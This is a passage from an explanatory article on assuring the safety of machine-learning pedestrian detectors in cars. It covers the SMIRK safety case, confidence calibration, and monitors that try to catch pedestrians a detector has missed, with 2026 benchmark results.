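The researchers conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements. Most of the margins are comfortable. For example, the requirements allowed it to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and with the check it missed about 3%. However, one requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five images, the detector must not miss a pedestrian more than once. With the check, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses. The researchers count this as a pass because their results table allows 3%, but the requirement as written allows only 1%. Without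 the check, the detector would have met the requirement, with two or more misses in 0.13% of sequences.

The team also tested the whole braking system in the simulator. They chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of settings, so that every pair of settings occurred together at least once. They added 13 scenarios with other shapes, then repeated all 38 with small random changes. SMIRK started to brake for every pedestrian, including the construction worker, and never for a shape. By the 3/n rule, 50 successful runs with pedestrians would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 6%, even if the runs were independent.

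In two of the 25 original scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian anyway. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² from that distance would have cut the impact speed to about 3.4 m/s. The paper doesn't explain why the brakes had so little effect. The test still counted as a pass, since SMIRK only had to start braking.

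### The structure of the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method that divides the argument for a machine-learning component into six stages and requires 34 documents.

| Stage | What the developers argue | Main evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | They have identified what the component must do for the car to be safe | Hazard analysis |
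| Requirements | The detailed requirements express those needs correctly | Formal inspection by the project partners |
| Data | The images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Image-generation scripts and automated checks |
| Learning | The model and its settings suit the task | Development log and internal test |
| Verification | The model meets the requirements on unseen data | Independent final test |
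| Deployment | The requirements still hold in the complete system | Simulated driving scenarios and a log of known errors |

Writing out the argument this way makes its weak points easier to find. For the deployment stage, for example, the researchers argue that not braking is an acceptable response to unfamiliar input because the driver remains in control, but none of their tests measured what a driver would do.

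The researchers claim to have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that the component is safe within its small domain. They don't claim the evidence would hold for a real car, and they give several reasons it might not. The simulated scenes contain almost nothing except what the team put in them, so the detector had little chance to confuse a pedestrian with a signpost or a bush. All the pedestrians share one radar signature. The safety case doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

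Their requirement that SMIRK not brake for a cube is also questionable, because a car shouldn't hit a solid cube either. The researchers assume that other systems in the car would deal with such objects, but their safety case includes no tests of those systems.

### Why confidence scores can stay high

It might seem simpler to use the detector's own confidence score as the monitor. This requires good calibration, meaning that about 90% of boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts N boxes into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

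ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of boxes in bin b. If all the boxes have a score of 0.9, and 90% are correct on familiar images but 70% on a new site, the error rises from 0 to 20 percentage points even though the scores haven't moved.

The scores can stay high because they depend on how far an input's features are on the "person" side of a boundary, and an input can be far on that side without resembling any training image. Many detectors convert an output f into a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), so an output of 3 gives 95%. If an unfamiliar image produces the same pattern of features at twice the strength, f may double to 6, which raises the confidence to 99.8%.

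Other networks divide 100% confidence among several classes, based only on the differences between their outputs. Outputs of 6, 1 and 0 give 99% confidence in the first class, and so do outputs of 2, −3 and −4. The energy score differs between the two cases, at −6.0 and −2.0. But when a network has a single output f, as in a detector that looks only for pedestrians, the energy is just −f and gives no information beyond the confidence score.

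Engineers can improve calibration by dividing the outputs by a constant, which they choose using images held back from training. This works on similar images, but the right constant for a new site may be quite different, and finding it requires labels from that site.

### A missed person leaves nothing to score

Even perfect calibration would not reveal a missed person, because confidence scores are assigned only to the boxes a detector produces. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for lidar detectors, notes that a missed object may leave no candidate detection. Energy, distance and reconstruction scores have the same limitation when a monitor computes them only for the detector's boxes.

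A monitor could get a perfect score on a benchmark even if the detector missed most of the unfamiliar objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the standard benchmark for out-of-distribution methods in object detection. In one part of it, a detector trained on driving images drew no box in 59% of the images, so the published AUROC and FPR95 figures for that part came from only about 40% of them.

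The replacement benchmark by Montoya and colleagues also counts how many unfamiliar objects detectors draw a box around. They found that detectors located objects similar to the training classes more easily, but mistook them for those classes more often. They studied unfamiliar kinds of objects, such as a camel on a road, so their results don't show how often detectors miss people in unfamiliar postures.

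A monitor can examine candidate detections that score below the detector's threshold, since some of the missed people will be among them. This helps with a kneeling worker who scores 0.3, but not with one for whom the detector produces no candidate.

### Monitors that don't need a box

Borg and colleagues first ran their autoencoder on whole camera images, which showed promise for detecting major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. But a cube on the road changed too few pixels to raise the error noticeably, so they switched to scoring only the contents of the box. The final SMIRK therefore has no separate check that the car is still within its operational design domain. A better design might use both scores, but the whole-image score would still miss a kneeling worker in an otherwise ordinary scene because the worker, like the cube, would change too few pixels.

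A monitor can also check whether detections are consistent over time. If a detector finds someone in nine images and loses them in the tenth, the person is probably still there. *Failing to Learn* (2017) used spatial and temporal information to flag missed objects. This kind of monitor might have flagged the lost pedestrian in the San Francisco crash, but it can't help with someone the detector never found.

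Disagreement between sensors or models can reveal people the detector misses. In SMIRK, the radar may report an object on a collision course while the camera's detector finds no pedestrian. SMIRK then does nothing, although the disagreement is a reason for caution. *TRIM* notes that adding sensors only for monitoring isn't always worth the cost in production vehicles. A second model is cheaper but is likely to miss the same people as the first.

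The most direct option is to train another network to predict when the detector has missed something. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) showed why this can work. When a traffic-sign detector missed a sign, its internal features usually still responded strongly at the sign's position. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) divides detection into four steps and traces a miss to a failure at one of them. An object lost at a late step has probably left more evidence in the features than one that hardly affected them.

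### Results from 2026

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a small network to read features from four levels of a detector's backbone and predict whether the detector had missed any vehicle or person in the image. They tested it with two detectors on two driving datasets:

| Detector and dataset | AUROC | Images with a miss that the monitor failed to flag |
|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 91.2% | 21.0% |
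| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 84.2% | 19.9% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 80.5% | 13.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 71.6% | 3.1% |

The 3.1% result comes with the lowest AUROC, 71.6%. A monitor with that AUROC can normally catch 97% of the bad images only by also flagging more than half of the good ones. Some of those false alarms may be due to labeling errors, since in a few examples the detector had found a real object that the annotators had left out.

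The monitor was also trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so the experiment doesn't measure how well it copes with distribution shift. Zimmermann and colleagues did measure this, and for people specifically. They took features from YOLOv8 and from DINO, a general vision model, and trained encoders to turn them into two vectors, a and b. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

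s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

Training pushes the vectors together for images in which YOLOv8 found everyone and apart for images in which it missed someone. The monitor accepts images that score above a threshold and rejects the rest. The researchers used ordinary COCO photographs to set the threshold at a false positive rate of 5%, then kept the same threshold for the unusual images in COCO-O.

| Monitor | Recall on accepted images, COCO | Recall on accepted images, COCO-O | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, COCO-O |
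|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% | – | – |
| Trained to predict missed people | 84.5% | 34.2% | 92.9% | 80.3% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 65.1% | 32.8% | 54.3% | 68.9% |
| ViM, another feature-based score | 65.5% | 32.4% | 53.3% | 66.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the two out-of-distribution scores predict missed people little better than guessing, because a detector can miss people even in images that resemble its training data.
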